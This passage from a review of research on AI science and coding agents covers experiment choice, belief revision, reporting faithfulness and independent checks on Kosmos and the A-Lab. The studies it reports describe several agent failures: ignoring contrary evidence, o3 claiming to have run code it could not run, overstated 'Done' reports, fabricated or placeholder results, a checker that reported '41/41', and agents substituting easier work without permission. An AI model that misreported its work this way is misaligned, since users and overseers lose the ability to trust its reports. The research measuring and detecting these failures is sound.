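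After 25 measurements, the system found a sufficiently accurate law in 78.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system that also combines a language model with equation fitting. The two systems differ in many ways, so Murphy also compared chosen measurements with random ones inside the same system. After 15 measurements on 12 reactions, the prediction error with chosen measurements was 31% of the error with random ones, or 13% with a different way of weighting the laws. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 13% to 70% and 6% to 29%, but both favour choosing. The language model's proposals raised the success rate after 15 measurements by 33 percentage points over using the nine standard laws alone.

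Murphy also had a language model predict reaction speeds directly from the data, without fitting any equations. It did slightly better with measurements it had chosen than with those the program had chosen. Measurements that distinguish between explicit laws may not be the most useful for a model that has no such laws to compare. The result is weak evidence that models can gain from choosing their own tests, although the two sets of data differed, whereas the active and passive groups in the nexiom experiment had the same data.

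*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The program chooses experiments based on what they should reveal about both the form of the law and its constants. On the two benchmarks used to compare ways of choosing experiments, this method gave a lower final error than random choice, though random choice eventually came close on one of them.

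They also measured how much the program contributes once the data are in. Opus and the program received the same 20 random measurements and the same list of 12 possible laws, which included the true one. Setting the average error at 1 when Opus predicted results directly, they found:

- 0.61 when Opus chose a law and its constants
- 0.37 when Opus chose the law and the program fitted the constants
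- 0.21 when the program did both

Opus was already good at recognising the true law. It picked that law 79.3% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the program, and it beat the program on two of the four benchmarks. Much of the improvement came from numerical fitting, which an agent that can run code could do itself.

All these tests of fitted laws took place in simulations, where the program could calculate what each law predicted for any experiment. An agent investigating a faulty server rarely has such equations, so it would have to estimate how likely a given test result is under each possible cause, as BED-LLM does.

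## Reading the result: whether agents change their conclusions

After a test, an agent has to notice the result, judge how much weight it deserves, revise its claim if necessary and use the revised claim in later work. In Bayes' rule, the weight is the likelihood ratio, and the updated probability becomes the starting point for the next update. An agent can go wrong at any of these steps even if it chose a good test. For example, it may overlook the result or take a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none.

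*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that kept its conclusion after noticing evidence against it. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum to check. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured one had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the same ester as its final answer.

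### Evidence that agents leave unused

To find out how common such failures are, Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or how a set of resistors was connected. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

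The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 626 of the traces in two passes. In the first, it marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and final answer. In the second, it linked them, such as from evidence to the judgment it informed or the hypothesis it contradicted. Evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to anything later in the trace.

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. They revised a hypothesis in response to refuting evidence in only 26% of traces.

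These are percentages of traces, so one ignored result is enough to put a whole trace in the 68%. If an agent had a 5% chance of ignoring each result, independently of the others, a trace with 20 results would have a 64% chance of containing at least one ignored result. This may explain why Claude, which made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces and GPT-OSS in only 35%. However, Claude also revised more often after a refutation (41% against 13%).

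The 26% doesn't mean that agents resisted refutation the other 74% of the time, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. A more direct measure is the share of traces with a contradiction that the agent never resolved, which was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS. The paper's figures for revision are also inconsistent. One table gives 41% for Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, but the accompanying text gives 4% and 1%.

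The labelling method probably inflated the amount of ignored evidence. Every tool output counted as evidence, even routine ones such as a list of files. Claude saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. It was also told to leave out any link it was unsure of. Three experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels in a sample of 25 traces, but they seem to have checked the links that Claude drew, not those it missed.

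An agent can also correct a mistake without announcing a new hypothesis. In one trace labelled as having no revision, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file. A later script used the correct file inside that folder, so the agent had apparently fixed the error. Similarly, an agent that leaves a report unopened may still get the result from another file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), three GPT-5 models left a chemistry simulator's report unopened in 42–60% of runs, but answered from smaller files of their own that held the same value.

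In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that more clearly mattered. They studied 95 failed runs from older public collections of multi-agent traces, again using Claude to label them. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error from the agents' later work. The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered.

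Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models, none newer than 2025, and current models may revise their conclusions more readily. But newer models have also failed a more direct test.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

A single trace can't prove that an answer is grounded. Two agents could run the same analysis and give the same answer, even though only one would have answered differently if the data had been different. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) therefore tests the same agents on altered versions of the data.

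They used 18 multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells, and about how common different types of cell are. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that identified the answer the data supported. They then made three kinds of edit and used the statistic to check that each had the intended effect:

- A harmless edit shuffled and renamed cells, which left the supported answer unchanged.
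- A withdrawal removed the evidence for the original answer, for example by deleting a gene.
- A reversal made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

The instructions were the same each time, and the agents had no web access. This tests grounding directly because a grounded answer should stay the same after the first edit and change after the other two. The harmless edit controls for random variation. Without it, a changed answer could just mean that the agent's answers vary from run to run.

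The Claude agents kept their answer 98% of the time after a harmless edit, the same rate as when they reran the original data. After a withdrawal, they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They said in only 35% of these runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. After a reversal, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

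One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. After Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 observed that the gene was missing but still chose it because it was "the only option left". The other options were well-known markers of other cells, so the agent could still use memory to rule them out.

Zhang and Li also calculated what they call evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports insufficient evidence after the withdrawal, and follows the reversal.

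| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit kept after withdrawal | Followed reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

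The models could answer most questions without any data, so a correct answer was weak evidence that they had used it. Haiku was the least accurate but had the highest grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to say so explicitly, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

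Prior knowledge seems to have been the main obstacle. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes throughout. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents now followed 93% of reversals, up from 58%, so they could evidently analyse the data but had often relied on what they remembered instead.

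It can be rational for an agent to keep its answer after seeing contrary data. Suppose it is 99% sure that PECAM1 is the right marker, and then sees data that would be 20 times as likely if the right marker were another gene. Its odds should fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, so it should still be 83% sure of PECAM1, though it should also mention the conflict. The agents' average stated confidence did fall, from 90 on the original data to 77 after a reversal, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed even biologically ordinary reversals only 67% of the time.

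The multiple-choice format also made the withdrawals harder to handle, because no option said the data were insufficient. With such an option added, the Claude agents kept less than half as much credit. The sample of 18 questions is small, but the pattern held for both companies' models and all three scaffolds.

### Giving a result too much weight

Agents can also trust a result too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserted plausible errors into the tool results of 14 models. The models repeated the false answer in 68.0% of cases with web search and 35.5% with a code executor. On questions they had answered correctly without a tool, the rates were still 56.4% and 33.5%. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, repeated false search results about half the time.

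Some agents questioned a result in their written reasoning and stated the correct value before giving the user the false one. As in the isopropyl ester case, they noticed a conflict but didn't resolve it.

An agent that always believed its tools would correctly follow every one of Zhang and Li's reversals but wrongly accept every false result from Yang and colleagues. The agents may have erred in opposite directions partly because a false search result states the wrong answer outright, whereas the gene data supported a new answer only after analysis. Whatever the reason, simply telling agents to trust results more, or less, would fix one error but risk worsening the other.

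### How close models come to Bayes' rule

Filbry and colleagues separated the arithmetic of updating from the rest of the process. They invented worlds in which a hidden protein belonged to one of eight classes. A model chose from six experiments, saw each result and then stated the probability of each class. It received the starting probabilities and an exact description of how each class affected the results, so a program could calculate the correct update. The researchers measured the model's error as

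KL(p ∥ q) = Σ p(θ) log [p(θ) / q(θ)]

where p(θ) is the correct probability of class θ, q(θ) is the model's, and the sum runs over all the classes. The error is zero if the two agree, and is especially large if the model nearly rules out a class that is still likely.

Without written reasoning, all five models tested made large errors. After several experiments, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three recent open models came close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent.

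In a harder version, the correct update had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised this, but without a way to run code it could report made-up simulation output. When it had Python, it wrote and ran a simulation, and its probabilities nearly matched the correct ones. Experiment access clearly replaced fabrication with a real result here, at least for something the agent could compute.

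These findings are compatible with the failures on gene data, because Filbry and colleagues told each model which results mattered and how likely they were under every hypothesis, and required it to state its updated beliefs. A chemistry agent has to identify the relevant results, estimate how likely they are under each hypothesis, and update its beliefs unprompted.

Models also had trouble keeping their beliefs consistent between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked them for the probabilities of logically related events. For example, a film can't be more likely to score above 95% than above 90%. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked in a single chat, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma. Seeing its earlier answers evidently helps a model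 stay consistent, which is one reason to have an agent keep a record of its beliefs.

### Whether a scaffold can improve revision

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds will not solve the problem and that developers will have to train models to reason differently. In their statistical analysis, scaffold choice accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in task success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

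But the comparison covered only ReAct and ordinary tool calling, which differ mainly in how the model writes its actions. Neither makes the agent state a hypothesis or record a belief. The 1.5% also concerns task completion, not belief revision. The labelled traces all came from ReAct, so they can't show whether even these two scaffolds differed in revision.

The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help on the procedural tasks. On the harder tasks, such as identifying ions or molecules, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. This suggests that a good start alone doesn't teach an agent to handle evidence well, but the experiment didn't test a scaffold that intervenes after every result.

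*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which an agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent log with a probability that it is true. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence that the agent certifies as sound. The software lets the agent call a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above, and refuted only at 20% or below. In one run, an agent studying crystal structures gave an explanation based on the electrons of certain metals a probability of 50%. After testing, it lowered the probability to 14% and rejected the explanation.

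Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with a planning agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, in three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol usually updated its beliefs after getting evidence. The protocol itself partly explains this difference, because it includes a tool for recording updates, and the researchers counted each use that changed a belief as an update. The planning agent had no such tool and may have changed its mind without stating a probability.

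The protocol also doesn't check whether the probabilities are right. The agent chooses them and judges its own evidence, and its conclusions couldn't be compared with a known correct explanation. Across three tasks, the evidence never overturned a hypothesis that started above 70%. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough.

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a scaffold led to correct explanations. The agent keeps several competing causal models, each a set of equations for how some variables affect others. It chooses an experiment for which the models predict different results, records each prediction and then runs the experiment. If a model's prediction fails, the agent revises that model and checks the new version against all the earlier results.

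The experiments took place in simulated worlds with known laws. With GPT-5.5, the scaffold raised the average score for explaining a world's physics from 52% to 75%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it raised the share of gene networks that the agent recovered exactly from 19% to 77%. Each comparison used the same underlying model and experimental budget with and without the scaffold.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from better revision. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the equations with hypotheses in prose, the physics score fell from 75% to 48%. Choosing experiments at random lowered it to 47%. Letting the agent rewrite its equations without the structured revision procedure lowered it only to 71%. Explicit equations and well-chosen experiments therefore mattered much more than the revision procedure, although equations also make it easier to see when a prediction has failed.

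Scaffolds can also guard against counting the same evidence twice. *EvoBelief* (2026) treats all the measurements from one experiment as a single test, so an agent can't build up support for a hypothesis by reading the same experiment several ways.

Filbry and colleagues found that a reasoning model that updated its own beliefs could perform about as well as one inside BED-LLM, which does most of the calculation outside the model. They still recommend an explicit record of beliefs, to keep an agent consistent between conversations and let people inspect its conclusions. Zhang and Li's altered data could test whether such a record improves grounding. If it does, the same model should follow more of the reversals with a record than without one.

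## Reporting the result: claims that the record does not support

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions on a task before it reports its conclusion, and the user often reads only that final message. Unlike a chatbot without tools, the agent has taken actions that it can misdescribe.

### Code that never ran

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published early examples from tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tools in these tests, so it could not run code, but it often told users that it had. In one conversation it gave a large number as prime and described a program it claimed to have used to check it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. In another conversation, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

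Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its GPT models, and suggested possible explanations. Training may have rewarded o3 for using a code tool, so that it went on describing the tool when it had none. OpenAI also removed the model's written reasoning from the conversation after each turn, so the model no longer had access to that reasoning when a user asked how it had got an answer.

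Such claims are harder to spot when the agent really does have the tool.

### How often coding agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues measured this in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They sampled 500 sessions, took one complete report from each session that had one, and removed reports outside the study's scope, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because a test was absent.

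Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%. The authors could not settle some claims because code or output was missing. They counted a report with only unsettled claims as clean, so the true share in these sessions may be higher. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and agents may behave differently on private company code.

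To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of 339 claims. Each was a claim that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the change had gone to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Six to-do items plus four new ones reported as 14 |
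| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component blamed for silence, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new fix said to be in a pull request that had merged an hour earlier |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result to a new branch in the main repository. But the pull request, a proposal for merging somebody's changes, followed a branch in the contributor's own copy, so it still showed conflicts, which is how the user noticed. Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page's requests always set the limit to 100, so the new default never applied.

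In both cases the agent did the work it described but inferred a false outcome. This is probably the easiest kind of false claim for a user to catch, because the program still doesn't work. A wrong count or a mistaken explanation can go unnoticed for much longer, so the 69.3% may overstate exaggerated success as a share of all misreporting. An admission is also weak evidence by itself, since a model may give in to an annoyed user. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the admitted claims against the records and set aside 56 that they could not settle from the records.

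Sorting out a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time. In a tenth of cases it took more than half an hour.

### True test results and false conclusions

The 225 tests in the "Done" case did pass, but they were irrelevant to where the change had gone. A test can also look directly relevant and still not support the claim. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes such a case in Django, a framework for building websites. A component that passes text to an output stream was ignoring the command to flush, which sends on any text still held in memory.

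Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, made the component flush after every write but left the flush command broken. The project's test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and checked that at least one flush had happened. The test passed because the writes triggered flushes, and the agent reported a fix. Gao then ran a stricter check that ignored any flush from the earlier write, and the command still did nothing. The patch also introduced a crash with output streams that can write but cannot flush.

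A report can give the correct verdict and still contain other errors. In another of Gao's experiments, two models read records of finished checks and reported what the records showed. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 16 of the answers misstated facts from the record and another 11 claimed more than the record covered.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined completion claims in a harder setting, where coding agents had to build or improve other agents on request. The agents' own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. All nine of these reports claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted a partial failure, so admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success, though the sample is small.

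These nine reports are about 15% of the total, well below the 37% in SWE-chat. The two figures measure different things, because Wang and colleagues counted only claims of completion that the records contradicted, while Yang and colleagues counted every kind of claim, including those that were only exaggerated. AI agents also did the initial labelling for AgentSWE, and the researchers then reviewed the labels.

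A report can agree with its records and still badly mislead the user. In eleven attempts, the newly built agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases its builder could see, but these agents averaged 9.9 on hidden cases drawn from the same written requirements. Reporting that all the examples passed would have been roughly true in those attempts, but it would have been almost no evidence that the agent did what the customer had asked.

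The agents produced by this process also misreported their work. Builders delivered 33 modified versions of existing agents, and 13 of these reported outcomes that their own logs or state contradicted. One agent, meant to update documentation, left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case but reported each run as complete.

### Finding false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check a report before anyone relies on it. It uses GPT-6 Astra, which receives the full report and the trace up to the report, but nothing after it. The model lists the checkable claims and compares each with the records, guided by the four categories of error. For a completion claim, for instance, it checks which parts of the task the agent finished. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons.

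The researchers compared it with the same model given the same material and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

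These percentages imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the simple request missed about 195 and raised about 80. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if unfaithful claims were spread evenly, almost three quarters of reports would contain one. The actual share was about half that. Unfaithful claims evidently cluster in certain reports, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the other claims in the same report.

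One report described a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, but the simple request didn't. FaithDetector could also be too strict. An agent installed some packages and said that this had created a certain file, as the installer normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, whereas the human annotators accepted the inference.

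The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the detector may miss the same kinds of false claims that the human annotators missed. Even so, the results show that a current model can find most of the false claims the annotators found, using only records that existed before the report was written.

### From placeholder data to subtler errors

Research agents write much longer reports, in the form of scientific papers. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) includes an early measurement of how well these papers matched the work. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out experiments for ten machine-learning projects. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment the agent was supposed to run.

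The agent often fabricated results after a program crashed or a package would not install. It wrote code that produced plausible-looking numbers and carried on, even when instructed not to. Human reviewers spotted some of the numbers because they made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 where random sampling should give about 0.5. An automated judge that could also inspect the code and logs found more.

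With only ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The model is also nearly two years old. Newer agents still misreport their research, but placeholder results seem much rarer.

The best evidence on newer agents comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 existing papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. All the follow-ups could be done in code. Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers.

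The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed description of the task. They had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to review its work, up to five times, unless it judged the paper complete.

The task description stated the standards of conduct in advance, including that every number had to trace back to a log. An automated judge then checked each paper, with its code and logs, against a list of integrity questions written for that problem. A paper passed only if it satisfied every item.

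| Agent | Papers that passed, of 15 | Integrity items satisfied | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 12 |
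| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. If 90% of the items had been enough to pass, the bottom six agents would still have had no passes, so the strict standard isn't the main reason for the failures. Scaffolds don't fully explain the gap between agents either. All four Claude models used the same scaffold, but Opus 5.5 satisfied 90% of the items and Opus 5 about 60%.

Lee and colleagues sorted the violations into seven categories, and a paper could fall into several:

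- The paper did not match its code or planned procedure (90 papers).
- Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85).
- The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed (68).
- The agent used data during development that it should have kept for the final test (23).
- Comparisons or conclusions were misleading (21).
- The paper misreported the results of the method it was meant to beat (15).
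- The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed (2).

The last figure contrasts sharply with the eight in ten from MLR-Bench. The tasks, judges and definitions differ, so the two numbers don't measure a trend precisely, but current agents do seem to run real experiments far more often. Half of the papers still contained a false claim about finished work. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real results attached to the wrong thing, rather than invented ones.

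Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers dishonest. The integrity questions can show that a paper disagrees with its records, but not whether the agent noticed the disagreement. Whether it noticed matters for fixing the problem. Judging from the traces, agents often seem to believe their false claims, but for a bad reason.

### A checker that reported 41 out of 41

In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to compare four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families only at setting 7. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished.

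The checker reused the launcher's list, which lacked the same four experiments, when it should have taken its list from the plan. It found output for every item and reported "41/41" complete. The agent trusted this result in its later reviews, so the four experiments never ran.

The checker could detect an experiment that had started and crashed, but not one that the agent had forgotten to schedule. It would have printed a perfect score whether or not the launcher's list was complete, so "41/41" was almost no evidence that the agent had carried out its plan. A checker that read the original plan would have listed the four missing experiments.

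Lee and colleagues call this lenient self-verification. An agent does it when it treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or when it accepts a result despite evidence against it. They read a random sample of 64 traces by hand and found it in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying again. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

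Of these habits, lenient checking may matter most for false reports, because it lets an agent cite a real check for a false claim. Telling such an agent to be honest, or to verify its work before reporting, may do little good if it believes it has already done so. It needs a check based on something other than its own earlier work, such as the user's list of requirements. But lenient checking appeared in nine out of ten traces, so it can't by itself explain why some agents did so much better than others. The better agents may have made fewer mistakes for their checks to miss.

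An agent can fail at the science and still report it faithfully, if its paper states the failures plainly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, saw that its new method missed a target and did worse than the old one on all three additional materials. It stopped improving the method and wrote a paper around these results.

### How much depends on one judge

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers, including 15 of its own. It found the fewest violations in its own papers. It graded each paper four times, and an item counted as satisfied only if at least three runs agreed. Repeated grading reduces random error but not any tendency of the model to favour its own work.

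To test the judge, the researchers asked the original papers' authors to criticise three follow-ups each, without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and with 83% of the other major weaknesses that its questions covered. This shows that the judge rarely missed what the experts saw. It doesn't show how often the judge found faults that weren't there, which would inflate the count of 114. The follow-ups came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test doesn't cover how the judge treats papers by GPT-6 Astra.

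The judge is also not perfectly consistent. It made the same integrity decision in all four runs for 86.5% of 52 papers. Claude Opus 5.5, tried as an alternative judge, did so for 69.2%. The exact number of passes for each agent is therefore less certain than the wide gap between the top three agents and the rest, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other two needs confirmation from a different judge.

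More time did not seem to help. Lee and colleagues found that among papers by the same agent, those that took longer were no more likely to satisfy the integrity questions. Across agents working on the same problem, papers from longer runs tended to be worse, mainly because the weakest agents were slow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of 19.5 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.9. Parts of this analysis use 105 papers instead of 135 and describe GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent to pass any integrity check, so they apparently leave out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. These are the two strongest newcomers, and they might make better use of extra time.

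### Experiments that no longer test the claim

A paper can match its code and logs exactly and still make a false claim if the agent changed the experiment. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 attempts to reproduce published machine-learning work. About 93% of the attempts ran successfully, but only 13 were free of shortcuts. Even if all the failed runs were among the other 17, about half of the attempts ran successfully but departed from the study they were meant to reproduce.

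The researchers found several kinds of departure, sometimes in the same attempt:

- **Unfinished experiments (16 attempts).** One agent tested a single configuration of an image generator out of the three required, skipped the comparison with older methods and presented the study as complete.
- **Unreported changes to the procedure (6).** An agent could not download the pretrained version of PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, so it trained one from scratch. Its scores were no longer comparable with the published ones.
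- **A missing method (5).** One system was supposed to retrieve documents and then write an answer. The part that wrote answers would not run, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up exact matches, which got similar scores without any training.
- **Too small a scale (4).** In a reduced version of one study, simple models beat U-Net, a network for outlining objects in images, and reversed the original paper's conclusion.

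Two attempts had a merely clerical fault, in which the agent saved correct numbers under the wrong names.

The lookup program shows why rerunning the code is not enough. Anyone who reran it would get the score reported in the paper. The false claim is that this score measures a system that writes answers, and a reader can discover that the claim is false only by comparing the code with the method it is supposed to implement. When Yu and colleagues removed checks from their auditing system, dropping the comparison of numbers lowered the system's average score by 0.7 points, while dropping the check on whether the procedure still made sense lowered it by 5.5.

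The researchers measured these rates on their own benchmark with their own auditing system, so the rates may not apply to other agents. Many of the shortcuts began with an ordinary problem, such as a computer running out of memory. An agent can respond by processing fewer images at a time, which usually leaves the experiment intact, but shrinking the images from 256 pixels across to 64 changes the experiment.

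Sometimes an agent lacks the resources to run the original experiment and has to run a different one. The result can still be useful if the agent reports the change. In this case, the agent's evidence could support the claim "Simple models beat U-Net in our small version of the study", but "The original conclusion was wrong" would have required an experiment at a scale where U-Net's advantage could appear.

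## Open-ended research and physical laboratories: how many findings held up

An agent's paper can follow its plan, match its logs and still be wrong about nature. Checking its findings requires repeating the analysis, examining the samples or running a further experiment. People have done this for only a few projects, often ones the developers chose to publicise, so we don't know how often agents' findings hold up in general. Some cases are well documented, and they fail at different points in the research.

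### Kosmos

Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) analyses existing data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks, which separate agents carry out by writing analysis code or searching the literature. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, which the system uses to propose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours, during which Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers on average. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the code behind it.

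Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Scientists then checked each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had used. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
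| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable when it interpreted its results. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Lower reliability is still plausible, because two people who run the same calculation should get the same number, but an interpretation also depends on assumptions that the data may not test.

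In one run, Kosmos analyzed measurements of brain chemicals from mice that researchers had cooled by activating a brain circuit, which protected the animals from brain injury. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The researchers had reached the same conclusion in work that was then unpublished. Nine of Kosmos's top fifteen chemicals matched theirs, and the estimated changes were almost identical (R² = 0.998). Because both analyses used the same measurements, this agreement confirms the calculations but not the accuracy of the measurements.

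Kosmos also ruled out that the brains were making more nucleotides from scratch, because the amounts of ingredients and products were not correlated. But the dataset recorded only the amount of each chemical, not how fast the brains made or used it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is not definitive.

Kosmos's developers present seven discoveries, of which three reproduce earlier findings and four are new. A specialist's independent analysis supported each one. Because the developers selected these seven, the discoveries show what Kosmos can do at its best. Some also need a different kind of check. For example, one is statistical evidence that high blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. An experiment that raised SOD2 would test this much more directly than a second analysis of the same data.

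### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes its own samples. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It runs on specialised software rather than a general language-model agent. Models trained on published recipes chose ingredients and temperatures for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument measured how the products scattered X-rays. Another program identified each product from its scattering pattern. If too little of the target had formed, the system tried a different recipe. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days.

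In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. They also objected to how the project had treated disorder. Each element has its own positions in the predicted crystals, but similar elements in real materials often share positions at random. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

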